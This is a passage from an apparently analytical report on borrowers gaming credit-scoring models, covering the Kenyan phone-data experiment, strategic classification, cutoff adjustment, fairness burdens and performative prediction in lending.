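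The bank would also hold too little capital. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* sets out the capital formulas for banks that estimate their own PDs. For an ordinary $10,000 consumer loan with an LGD of 60%, the required capital is about $860 at a PD of 12% and $1,230 at 30%, so the bank would be about $370 short for each evader, in addition to the missing $1,080 in provisions.

The shortfall becomes visible only when borrowers start to default. BIS guidance distinguishes a PD, which is a forecast, from a default rate, which measures actual defaults. In this example the forecast is 12% and the default rate would be about 13.6%. A gap that small could easily come from chance or a weaker economy, so a lender would struggle to trace it to ten evaders among 110 borrowers.

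Baviskar draws conflicting conclusions about provisions from the portfolio simulation, finding in one passage that the model overestimated defaults among high-risk borrowers after the attack, but warning in another that banks might set aside too little because the model missed more defaulters. Both errors can occur at once for different borrowers, but the total predicted loss went up while the number of defaults stayed the same. Unless the original forecast was too low, a lender using the new total would set aside too much.

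### An inverted cutoff and an unfinished reference

Baviskar's portfolio paper also gives a formula for the best cutoff, but the numerator is wrong. The correct cutoff is the break-even PD, M / (M + L), where M is the profit on a repaid loan and L is the loss on a defaulted one. Elkan (2001) derives the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* by comparing the expected costs of the two decisions. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the same rule, with the cost of a false alarm in the numerator. Baviskar uses the cost of a missed defaulter as the numerator, which gives L / (M + L).

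For the earlier $10,000 loan, the mistake moves the cutoff from 16.7% to 83.3%. A lender that used the higher cutoff would approve someone with a PD of 80% and lose $4,560 on average. The inverted formula also makes the lender more lenient as defaults become more expensive. The formula would be correct if the model predicted the chance of repayment instead of default.

The mistake may not have affected the results, because Baviskar chose cutoffs by calculating the cost at many values. The best cutoff rose under attack. A higher cutoff makes sense when an untargeted attack has inflated most people's PDs, but it would be the wrong response to the defaulters in the 100-applicant example, who get loans unless the cutoff falls below 35%.

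The references also contain errors. One entry in the portfolio paper has a row of x's where part of the preprint's number should be, and the two papers cite the same 2021 article by Bastani in *Management Science* under completely different titles. These errors suggest careless checking, though they don't show that the simulations are wrong. Careless checking matters more than usual here because the results are hard to verify. The portfolio paper calls its method fully reproducible but doesn't identify the dataset or give the LGD or EAD. Its 5% figure is best treated as an illustration of the method, and the 212.5% figure should not be used to estimate losses.

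### What a sound estimate needs

A lender wants to know how much worse off it is because some applicants manipulated their applications. For N applicants, that cost is

N × m × s × (p × (M + L) − M)

Here m is the share of applicants who manipulate, s is the share of manipulators who get a loan only because they manipulated, and p is the share of these evaders who default. The part in brackets is the average loss on one evader, which was $960 for the earlier applicant with a true PD of 30%.

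Suppose 3% of 10,000 applicants manipulate their applications and 40% of those succeed. The lender then has 120 evaders and loses about $115,000. If all 10,000 manipulate with the same success rate, the loss is $3.84 million. The loss is proportional to m, the share of applicants who manipulate, but neither of Baviskar's simulations estimates m because both attack every application in the test set.

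The attack has to be targeted and limited to manipulable features. The calculation also has to exclude people the lender still refuses. Elkan makes this point about a well-known German credit dataset, whose cost table treats refusing a good customer as more expensive than refusing a bad one. The lender's cash flow is the same in both cases because it makes no loan. Its lost profit on a good customer belongs in the comparison only if the calculation also counts profit on approved good customers. In the Lending Club simulation, much of the $491 comes from people whose predicted PDs are so high that no sensible lender would approve them.

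The value of p has to come from actual defaults, so the lender must wait for loans to run their course. A five-year loan made in December 2015 is due to end in December 2020. Liashkov and colleagues point out that if a study keeps only finished loans, its most recent loans will include too many early defaults and early repayments. A lender that estimates p too soon can therefore get it wrong even if every default in its records is real.

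To estimate m and s, a lender could check a random sample of approved applications against employers' or tax records, as researchers did with mortgages after the housing boom, then rerun the model with the verified figures. Anyone whose application would now fail is an evader, and the lender could follow these borrowers until their loans end. The sample has to be random because checking only the loans that default would miss the evaders who repaid in full.

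## A field experiment in Kenya on gaming phone-based scores

A lender that verifies a random sample of approved applications can estimate how many borrowers manipulated its current model. The sample can't show how people would respond to a new model, or to the current one if its formula became public. To predict that, the lender needs to know how hard each feature is to change. Kireev and colleagues made up several of the prices they assigned to such changes in the Home Credit data. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured the difficulty by paying people in Nairobi to change how they used their phones. They then built these measurements into a scoring rule and tested it against an ordinary one.

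### Lending on the evidence of a phone

A digital credit app runs in the background on the borrower's phone and records calls, movements, social media use and much else. The lender uses machine learning to turn these records into a credit score and lends to people who score high enough. According to an estimate that Björkegren and colleagues cite, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time of the experiment. A typical loan was about $4.80.

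The evidence that borrowers game these scores is mostly anecdotal. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a scammer used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. People surveyed in Kenya and Tanzania listed getting larger loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in a mobile money account. This shows that ordinary customers think about what lenders can see, but someone who saves more may really be a safer borrower. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, add that several lenders restricted lending after experiencing manipulation.

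### Fitting a rule to behaviour it will change

The economists use a linear rule, in which a person's reward is a starting amount plus a weight for each behaviour:

reward = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Changing behaviour k by d actions costs the person ½ × (c_k / γ) × d². Here c_k is higher for behaviours that are harder to change, and γ is the person's gaming ability. With this quadratic cost, each extra action takes more effort than the one before. People keep going until the next action costs as much as it pays, which happens at

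d = γ × β_k / c_k

Someone with a γ of 2 therefore changes twice as much as someone with a γ of 1.

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit how people behaved before the rule existed. The manipulation-robust estimator chooses them to fit the behaviour that the rule itself will produce:

α, β = the values that minimise the average of (y − α − Σ β_k × (x_k + γβ_k / c_k))²

Here y is the reward the person should receive and x_k is what they would do without any incentive. Each weight appears twice inside the brackets because raising it changes both how much a behaviour counts and how far people will change that behaviour.

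If everyone had the same gaming ability, manipulation would waste effort but would not make the predictions less accurate. All rewards would rise by the same amount, which the designer could subtract from the starting amount. Predictions become less accurate when ability differs, because a skilled manipulator can look the same as someone who behaves that way naturally.

For an invented example with two behaviours, suppose the right reward for each person is

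$20 + $4 × texts + $3 × people called

The two behaviours, texts and the number of people called, are measured in standard deviations from the average and are unrelated. Texts predict the right reward better but are cheaper to change. Changing texts by d costs d² dollars, while changing the number of people called by d costs 10d² dollars, so c is 2 for texts and 20 for people called. Half the population responds to the rule and the other half ignores it, but the two halves are otherwise alike.

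Under the original weights, responders raise texts by 4/2 = 2 and people called by 3/20 = 0.15. This adds $8.45 to their reward without changing what they should get. For other weights w₁ and w₂, a responder gains

G = w₁²/2 + w₂²/20

The best starting amount takes half of G off everyone's reward, so that responders get G/2 too much and the others G/2 too little. The average squared error is then

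(4 − w₁)² + (3 − w₂)² + G²/4

Setting its slope to zero for each weight gives

w₁ = 4 / (1 + G/4) and w₂ = 3 / (1 + G/40)

These equations hold simultaneously when G is about $3.00, which makes the weights 2.29 and 2.79. The table compares this rule with some simpler ones. The typical error is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error.

| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on people called | Typical error after people respond |
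|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4.00 | 3.00 | $5.98 |
| Original weights, lower starting amount | 4.00 | 3.00 | $4.23 |
| Texts left out | 0 | 2.97 | $4.01 |
| Manipulation-robust | 2.29 | 2.79 | $2.29 |

Texts now get less weight than the number of people called, but they are still too informative to drop. If nobody changed their behavior in response, the robust rule would still be off by $2.29, while the original formula would be exact.

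Björkegren and colleagues found the same shift of weight in their own two-behaviour simulation. They also tried LASSO, a common form of regression that shrinks all the weights and drops weak features. LASSO dropped the hard-to-change behaviour because that was the weaker predictor in the original data.

### Paying people to reveal their costs

The economists worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. Each participant installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use. In some weeks, the app paid them only for taking part, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, it offered a random payment for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few offers instead deducted money for each action.

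Because the payments were random, the economists could attribute differences in behaviour to the money. If one cent per text leads a person with a γ of 1 to send about 29 more texts a week, c is 1/29, or 0.035. The first column of figures below gives their estimates, and the other two are calculated from the model for a person with a γ of 1.

| Behaviour | Cost coefficient c | Extra actions a week at one cent each | Cost of ten extra actions |
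|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 | 1.8 cents |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 | 1.9 cents |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 | 2.9 cents |
| Making a call | 0.480 | 2.1 | 24 cents |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 | 56 cents |
| Calling with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 | 97 cents |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 | $3.02 |

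Calls were harder to change than texts, and incoming communication was harder to change than outgoing. Patterns, such as day-to-day variation in the number of texts, were harder to change than simple counts. People who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation about 9% easier than others did. Much larger differences between people were not linked to any such observable trait. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

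Individual estimates are noisy. In a direct comparison, a payment of one cent per text produced 24.5 more texts (standard error 16.1). The evidence that people responded to payments in general is much stronger. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as the quadratic cost implies, although people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards.

The very high cost estimates are not very reliable. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the cost coefficient for making the average evening call a second longer rises from 19 in the preliminary estimates to 19,761 in the final ones, while the coefficient for texts sent is 0.03 in both. The method pushes costs towards infinity when the data show little response, so a huge figure probably means that the experiment detected no change in that behaviour. A determined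 borrower might still be able to change it.

A lender could not ask applicants to spend weeks in an experiment, but one paid week per person might be enough. The economists re-estimated the costs using one randomly chosen paid week for each person and repeated this many times. The averages of these estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with the full results, though any single draw would be noisier. They also asked 171 people, including some experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, and respondents badly underestimated how easily people could change the number of texts they sent.

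### Rewards for looking like a high earner

In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it classified them as members of a certain group, such as high earners. Each person's reward came from either an ordinary LASSO rule or a robust one, chosen at random. Some participants knew only which group the reward was for. Others also saw the formula and had a calculator that showed how much different behaviour would earn.

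Each rule used at most three behaviours, so that it would fit on a small screen. These were the weights for guessing income, in cents per action:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule put 73% less weight on texts sent but only 13% less on calls made. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are still cheap to change, but slightly less so.

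Across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess, the typical errors were:

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than that of the secret ordinary rule, which Björkegren and colleagues describe as a 59% cut in the cost of transparency. Disclosure raised the robust rule's own error by 11%. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). When both were secret, their errors differed by 2%, which could easily be due to chance.

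Earlier versions of the study gave different figures for the loss from disclosure. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) put it at 23% for standard models and about 8% for the robust one. The 2023 version reported 17% and 6%. The current figures of 23% and 9.3% come from the October 2025 manuscript, and the August 2026 appendix has the same underlying errors. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in its ninth issue of 2026, according to EconPapers.

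Secrecy worked partly because people guessed wrong about what the formula rewarded. When they didn't know the formula, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that lowered their reward, but when they knew it, about 75% were in the direction that raised their reward. A lender that has to explain its refusals can't count on applicants continuing to guess wrong.

### How much of the effect would carry over to lending

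The income results are much weaker than the pooled ones. Disclosure raised the ordinary income rule's error by less than 4%, and the robust rule's 5% advantage after disclosure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). People had little reason to game this rule. At the measured costs, someone with a γ of 1 who saw the ordinary formula would send about 11 fewer texts, make one more call and earn roughly 5 cents more. The effort would offset half of that gain, leaving a net benefit of less than 3 cents.

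The rule also predicted income poorly even without manipulation. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, which makes the typical error before any manipulation only about 5 cents lower than the error from paying everyone the same amount. Most of the $3.55 error under secrecy was therefore unrelated to gaming.

Some of the other targets, such as phone activity and the number of texts a person had sent in their first week, were easier to game. A rule for guessing past texting will tend to rely on texts, which are the easiest behaviour to change, so these targets may account for much of the pooled effect. The economists also chose targets partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed, and they acknowledge that this favours targets that are sensitive to manipulation. The 23% is therefore probably higher than it would be for a typical set of targets.

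The experiment lost a week of data to a server failure. Its robust rules were based on preliminary cost estimates, most of which had a small error in how they treated gaming ability. The median rule still achieved 90% of the improvement that the final method predicts. The disclosed robust rules also kept their advantage when the economists excluded people who had already been paid to change the same behaviours.

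The larger gap is between this experiment and actual lending. Financial regulations prevented the economists from making loans, so they observed no defaults. Calling more people doesn't raise anyone's income, so any change in behaviour was pure gaming. A borrower who saves to impress a lender, however, may also become more likely to repay. Squared error also treats overpaying and underpaying as equally bad, but on the earlier $10,000 loan, approving a defaulter costs the lender five times as much as refusing a good borrower.

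The experiment's incentives also differed from those of real borrowing. The average reward under disclosed rules was $3 to $4, close to the typical digital loan of $4.80, but participants kept the money. Someone who means to repay a $4.80 loan gains far less than $4.80 from approval. For a large loan, or for a borrower who doesn't plan to repay, the incentive would be much stronger than anything the app offered. Lenders also refuse loans at a cutoff, where a tiny change in the score can decide whether an applicant is approved, while the experiment's rewards rose smoothly.

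The experiment supports the model's ranking of the rules more than its estimates of the damage from disclosure. The model predicted that disclosure would raise the ordinary rules' error to $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. A lender could use such a model to identify rules that are dangerous to disclose, but shouldn't base its budget on the predicted loss.

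### Dropping the cheapest features

A lender that has measured these costs can also use a simpler defence, which is to remove the features that are easiest to change and train an ordinary model on the rest. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in simulations using the experiment's costs. The table shows their predictions of the typical error after disclosure, along with the result for a robust rule based on the survey guesses.

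| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Ordinary, without the cheaper half of behaviours | $3.602 | $4.991 |
| Ordinary, without the cheapest three quarters | $3.615 | $4.999 |
| Robust, using survey guesses | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Robust, using measured costs | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, removing the half of the behaviours that were easier to manipulate achieved 96% of the robust rule's improvement. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than doing nothing, though all the differences were about two cents or less. The loss was much larger for Home Credit, where removing every changeable feature eliminated 69% of the model's improvement over guessing. The survey guesses achieved 81% of the robust rule's improvement for income. Even a rough idea of which features are easy to manipulate can therefore help, but a lender still has to check that the remaining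 features predict repayment.

### Why retraining may never settle

Many companies respond to manipulation by retraining their models on recent data. This can fail even when people's habits and costs never change, because each new model fits the behaviour that the previous one produced.

Take the two-behaviour example again, but suppose that nobody can change people called and that texts cost a quarter as much to change as before. If the current weight on texts is w, responders raise their texts by 2w. Since only half the population does this, the variance of texts rises from 1 to 1 + w². Ordinary regression on the new data then gives texts a weight of

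new weight = 4 / (1 + w²)

If the weight on texts starts at 4, retraining changes it to 0.24, then 3.79, then 0.26, and it eventually alternates between about 3.73 and 0.27. A high weight leads people to manipulate their texts, which makes texts look useless, so the next model gives them little weight. People then stop manipulating, texts look informative again, and the weight rises.

At the original cost, the swings die out and the weight settles at about 2.7, still above the best weight of about 2.4. Retraining treats the current manipulation as fixed, while the robust estimator accounts for how lowering the weight would reduce manipulation.

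Björkegren and colleagues show much larger failures in a simulation with three behaviours, in which half the population finds manipulation ten times easier than the other half. The original model had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 in use. Retraining first lowered the error in use to 1,491, then raised it to 4,215. After about a thousand rounds, it still swung between 1,101 and 8,401. Each model looked accurate on its own training data, with an error below 2. The robust rule had an error of 6.86 in use.

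Much of this failure comes from discarding old data. When Björkegren and colleagues trained each new model on all the data collected so far, the error fell to 10.1 by the third model and settled at 7.2, only 5% above the robust rule's error. The first two models still failed badly, and a lender would have used both to make loans.

Retraining did better in simulations based on the Kenyan costs. It came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for the model predicting income, but the model predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than before any retraining. A lender also has to wait for outcomes between rounds. If it makes three-year loans and waits for each group of loans to finish, four rounds take 12 years.

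### When manipulation improves a prediction

A person's ability or willingness to manipulate can itself be useful information about them. In the first version of the two-behaviour example, responders were paid $8.45 too much. If they had deserved $8.45 more for reasons that neither behaviour revealed, the original formula would have set everyone's payment correctly.

Björkegren and colleagues simulated what happens when people who deserve a higher reward find manipulation easier, and when they find it harder. In the first case, the ordinary rule's squared error fell from 24.6 before people responded to 20.5 afterwards. The robust rule used more of this information and reduced the error to 10.4. In the second case, the ordinary rule's error rose to 80.1 and the robust rule's to 29.5.

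Either pattern is plausible in lending. Keeping money in an account for months to qualify for a larger loan takes some of the same discipline as repaying the loan. But a person who doesn't intend to repay has more to gain from studying the score, as the man with 30 SIM cards did. The robust estimator can use either pattern only if the training data include a characteristic that is correlated with gaming ability. In Kenya, that characteristic was nearly always self-reported technical skill, which accounted for very little of the difference in gaming ability between people.

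## Raising the cutoff when applicants game FICO scores

The Kenyan experiment changed the weights inside a scoring rule. A lender that buys FICO scores can't change the weights because another company calculates the scores, but it can choose its own cutoff. If applicants can pay to raise their scores, a higher cutoff keeps out people the lender would rather refuse. It also makes some creditworthy applicants pay for points they would not otherwise need.

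### Why the cutoff goes up

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model as a game with two moves. The lender first announces a rule, knowing what it costs applicants to change their features. Applicants see the rule and change their features if the gain exceeds the cost. The lender wants to judge applicants by their original features, so it anticipates their response when choosing the rule.

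Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, approval is worth G dollars, and each extra point costs c dollars. An applicant with a score of x needs t − x points to reach a cutoff of t, and buys them if

c × (t − x) < G, or equivalently x > t − G/c

Everyone within G/c points of the cutoff therefore moves up to it. If the lender wants to approve only people whose honest score is at least t₀, it should announce

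t = t₀ + G/c

For example, suppose the right cutoff for honest scores is 58, approval is worth $1,500 to an applicant, and each added point costs $100. Applicants will then buy up to 15 points. If the lender leaves the cutoff at 58, it approves people with honest scores as low as 43. If it announces a cutoff of 73, only people with honest scores of 58 or above can reach it for $1,500 or less, so the lender approves the same people it would if nobody could manipulate their scores.

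How far to raise the cutoff depends heavily on the price of a point. In the earlier comparison of purchased card accounts, a point cost roughly $43 to $290, which would mean raising the cutoff by 5 to 35 points. Raising the cutoff also does little against fraud. A borrower who plans to keep the whole $10,000 would pay for 100 points at $100 each, so no cutoff on the scale would keep them out.

To see who is worse off, suppose there are ten applicants at each score. At a score of 58, the true probability of default is 16.7%, the break-even level for the earlier $10,000 loan. With each additional point earned without gaming, that probability falls by half a percentage point and the lender's expected profit on a loan rises by $36.

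| Cutoff | Honest scores of people who move up | Lender's loss from manipulation | Spent by applicants who start at 58 or above | Spent by applicants who start below 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 43 to 58 | $40,500 | $0 | $112,500 |
| 65.5 | 50.5 to 65.5 | $10,125 | $28,125 | $84,375 |
| 73 | 58 to 73 | $0 | $112,500 | $0 |

Applicants spend $112,500 in every case, but a higher cutoff shifts that spending from people the lender would rather refuse to people it wants to approve. Raising the cutoff by 7.5 points saves the lender about $30,000 and costs creditworthy applicants about $28,000. Raising it another 7.5 points saves the lender only about $10,000 more and costs those applicants another $84,000.

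Hardt and colleagues prove that a lender can also get very close to the best possible accuracy when it uses many features, provided the costs are "separable". This means that each application can be assigned a number, and changing one application into another costs the increase in that number, or nothing if the number falls. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes this as unrealistic, because for any two applications, an applicant could change at least one into the other for free. That makes sense for a single score, which costs nothing to lower, but much less sense when one applicant has a high income and a new credit card and another has a low income and a 20-year-old card.

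Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find a fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

### What creditworthy applicants pay

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure both sides of this trade-off. They define the lender's utility as the share of applicants it classifies correctly after they have responded to the rule. Social burden is the average amount that people who would repay must spend to get approved. With a fixed price per point, it is

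burden = average of c × max(0, t − x) over everyone who would repay

Suppose five such people have scores of 50, 60, 65, 70 and 90, and each extra point costs $100. At a cutoff of 58, only the first falls short, by eight points, so the burden averages $160 per person. At a cutoff of 73, it averages $940. That average includes $2,300 for the person who scores 50, even though they would give up rather than pay that much for a $1,500 gain. Burden therefore measures the average cost of reaching the cutoff, whether or not people would pay it.

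Milli and colleagues prove that any cutoff that gives a lender higher utility than the cutoff for honest scores also imposes a higher burden. The lender's best cutoff carries the highest burden of any it would sensibly choose. Their measure of utility treats approving a defaulter and refusing a repayer as equally bad, which puts the cutoff for honest scores at a PD of 50%. The same reasoning should hold for a lender that breaks even at a PD of 16.7%, because a higher cutoff still filters out the riskiest people first.

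They recommend considering cutoffs between the two extremes. One option is a Nash equilibrium, here a cutoff that the lender has no reason to change once it takes applicants' behaviour as given. In the invented example, the lowest such cutoff is 65.5. Everyone who raises their score ends up at exactly 65.5, so the lender can't tell them apart, and lending to the group just breaks even.

To study how the burden falls on different groups, Milli and colleagues used 301,536 FICO scores from TransUnion data, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically used a cutoff of 58 for loans at prime rates.

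Among people who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a larger share of them fell below any given cutoff. Raising the cutoff by one point means that every repayer below it needs one more point. The gap between the two groups' burdens therefore grows by

c × (share of Black repayers below the cutoff − share of white repayers below it)

If those shares were 40% and 20%, for instance, and each point cost $100, every extra point on the cutoff would add $20 to the gap. In the simulations, raising the cutoff widened the gap at every price the researchers tried, and widened it faster when points were more expensive.

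Black applicants may also pay more for each point they add to their scores. Milli and colleagues point to the wage gap, which makes it harder to reduce debt by earning more. If two groups had identical scores but one paid 50% more per point, its burden would be 50% higher. With the five repayers above, the difference in burden between the groups would be $80 at a cutoff of 58 and $470 at 73.

The researchers assumed these prices instead of measuring them, so the study is better evidence that a higher cutoff widens the gap than of how much. The scores also come from real credit records, which already include any gaming people had done.

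### One cutoff for people with different costs

Unequal prices also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose group A pays $100 a point and group B pays $150. The lender would need a cutoff of 73 for group A and 68 for group B to judge both correctly, but anti-discrimination law generally prevents it from setting different cutoffs for protected groups. If it sets a single cutoff of 70, it approves members of group A who start at 55 or above and members of group B who start at 60 or above. It therefore accepts some members of group A it should refuse and refuses some members of group B it should accept.

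Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that any sensible rule wrongly approves only people with low costs and wrongly refuses only people with high ones. The lender can't avoid this by learning the costs more precisely, because it results from applying one rule to both groups.

Helping the disadvantaged group pay for manipulation can backfire. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, rescaled to 100 points, advantaged applicants qualify at an honest score of 40 and disadvantaged applicants at 30. Without a subsidy, the lender sets the cutoff at 39.8, which admits exactly the qualified disadvantaged applicants but also admits advantaged applicants with honest scores as low as 27.2. When the lender can offer a subsidy, it pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cutoff to 54.6.

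The lender now refuses qualified members of the disadvantaged group who score between 30 and 34.8. A member who scores 35 still gets approved but must spend 99% of what approval is worth, up from 47%. Advantaged applicants are worse off too, so only the lender gains. These results depend on the cost curves in the example, although Hu and colleagues found similar outcomes with other curves.

*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result because its subsidy pays for genuine improvement and leaves the cost of manipulation unchanged. In that model, a large enough subsidy narrows the gap between groups in how many people improve. The lender also benefits under some assumptions about costs.

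### When the lender can't see who games easily

If some applicants can manipulate their scores more easily than others and the lender can't tell which, raising the cutoff can't undo the manipulation, because two people with the same score may have had very different scores before it. The Kenyan researchers dealt with this by putting less weight on behaviours that were easy to change. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why a lender might struggle to keep such weights low.

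In their model, a person's observed score is

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the score without manipulation, γ is the person's gaming ability, m is how manipulable the score is in general, and β is the weight the lender puts on it. In their simplest example, η and γ are unrelated and vary equally, and m is 1. If the lender also adjusts its starting amount, its average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first part is the cost of underusing the score, and the second is the noise from gaming.

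| How the lender sets the weight | Weight β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits it to data from before any gaming | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Allows for how the weight affects gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A lender that doesn't expect gaming does no better than one that ignores the score. Retraining recovers most of the loss, but the best weight, 0.59, is lower than the one retraining produces. Once the lender uses 0.59, however, a weight of 0.74 will fit its new data better. If it then raises the weight, applicants game more and the extra accuracy disappears.

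Frankel and Kartik argue that deliberately underusing credit information puts a bank at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a competitive market should settle at a weight of 0.68. They suggest this could justify government intervention. The best weight reduces the error by only 9% here, but the benefit can be much larger when people with low natural scores are the best at gaming.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the reward for a high score grows, the score reveals more about people's ability to game it and less about their natural behaviour. Showing the score to more observers can therefore make it less informative for those who already use it. For example, if landlords start checking credit scores, people have more reason to manipulate them, and lenders may learn less from them.

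Making a score harder to game doesn't always reduce gaming either. Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that a partial improvement can increase gaming when the score determines prices, such as credit terms, and most of its variation comes from features people can game. Lenders trust the improved score more, which increases the reward for gaming it faster than the improvement limits what gaming can achieve.

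### Keeping the rule secret

A lender that raises its cutoff to 73 is relying on creditworthy applicants to raise their scores. If it keeps the cutoff secret, they may not know how many points they need. Someone with an honest score of 65 who believes the cutoff is 70 will spend $500 to reach 70 and still be three points short.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss the price of opacity. It is the error rate of a manipulation-robust rule when applicants have to guess it, minus its error rate when they know it. They tested this with 20,222 loans from Prosper and six features, including available credit, card use and length of credit history. Simulated applicants saw the features of a limited number of other people and the decisions those people received, estimated the rule from them, and changed their own features accordingly.

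When applicants knew the rule, the robust model was about as accurate as an ordinary model when no one manipulated their application, which was right 84% of the time. When applicants had seen only a few examples, secrecy reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Even after 4,096 examples, the loss was about 4 points.

A small mistake about the rule can do this much damage because applicants raise their scores only as far as they think they need to. If everyone believes the cutoff is 72.9 when it is really 73, all the applicants who raise their scores to meet it stop just short, and the lender refuses them. If they believe it is 73.1, only the few who now find the increase too expensive give up.

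Secrecy was also hardest on people with few contacts. Ghalme and colleagues let applicants learn from people up to two links away in the social network on Prosper's site. One applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but almost all of her contacts had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion about the rule, changed her features and was refused too.

In the Kenyan experiment, by contrast, even the robust rule was more accurate when it was secret. But participants earned rewards on a sliding scale, so a wrong guess changed the reward gradually instead of turning an approval into a refusal. The experiment also used real people, while Ghalme and colleagues simulated the responses and treated Prosper's own risk scores, not actual defaults, as the correct answers. A lender that wants secrecy could keep the ordinary cutoff of 58, but it would be a mistake to demand 15 extra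 points without telling applicants.

### Shrinking the weights

Lenders that build their own models often use regularization, which penalizes large weights to stop a model from fitting quirks in its training data. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, show that it also limits manipulation. With quadratic costs like those in the Kenyan study, manipulation raises the prediction by

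Σ βⱼ² / c

where βⱼ is the weight on feature j and c is how costly the features are to change. With weights of 4 and 3 and a c of 5, every prediction rises by 5 points. Shrinking both weights by a quarter reduces the rise to 2.8 points, a fall of 44%.

Regularization is only a rough remedy. The lender can instead subtract the full 5 points from everyone's score, which is the same as raising the cutoff by 5. The correction is different when the cost of changing a feature depends on the percentage change, as it might when applicants lie about their income. If everyone exaggerates income by 10%, people with high incomes add more dollars, so the lender has to divide the weight on income by 1.1. Both corrections assume that everyone faces the same costs and that the lender knows them.

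Once the lender raises the cutoff to correct for manipulation, applicants as a group gain nothing from manipulating their scores, but anyone who stops will fall behind. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that a lender ignores what applicants spend on manipulation, so it regularizes less than would be best for society. Averaging different models can reduce this spending. Suppose one model puts a weight of 4 on the first feature and none on the second, and another does the reverse. Averaging them gives each feature a weight of 2, which halves what applicants spend because their spending depends on the squares of the weights.

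### Retraining as applicants adapt

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats gaming as one example of a wider problem, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. A bank that considers someone risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper judges a model by its performative risk, meaning its average error on the data its own use produces. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, and performatively stable if retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

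Their example of a biased coin shows the difference. In a lending version, suppose a risky group would have a PD of 70% if predictions had no effect, and each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds a tenth of a point to the true PD. The stable model predicts 72.2%, and 72.2% of the group defaults. The optimal model predicts 75%, and 72.5% default. The optimal model overstates the risk, but its average error is slightly lower because its higher prediction causes more defaults, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A model with lower prediction error can therefore be worse for borrowers, and even for the lender.

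Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable model if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data, and if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the earlier example with texts, the weight kept swinging between 3.73 and 0.27 because people responded too strongly. Under similar conditions, every stable model is also close to an optimal one. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the stable value is 0.68 and the optimal value is 0.59.

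They illustrated the theory with a credit-scoring simulation that starts with real data and uses a formula for how applicants respond. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) built on that simulation, repeatedly retraining a neural network while applicants changed the features under their control. The paper attributes its results to the network learning to rely less on those features and more on the others. Because the applicants followed a formula, the simulation can show whether retraining stabilizes under an assumed response, but not whether real borrowers respond that way.

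### Applicants who don't respond, and applicants who improve

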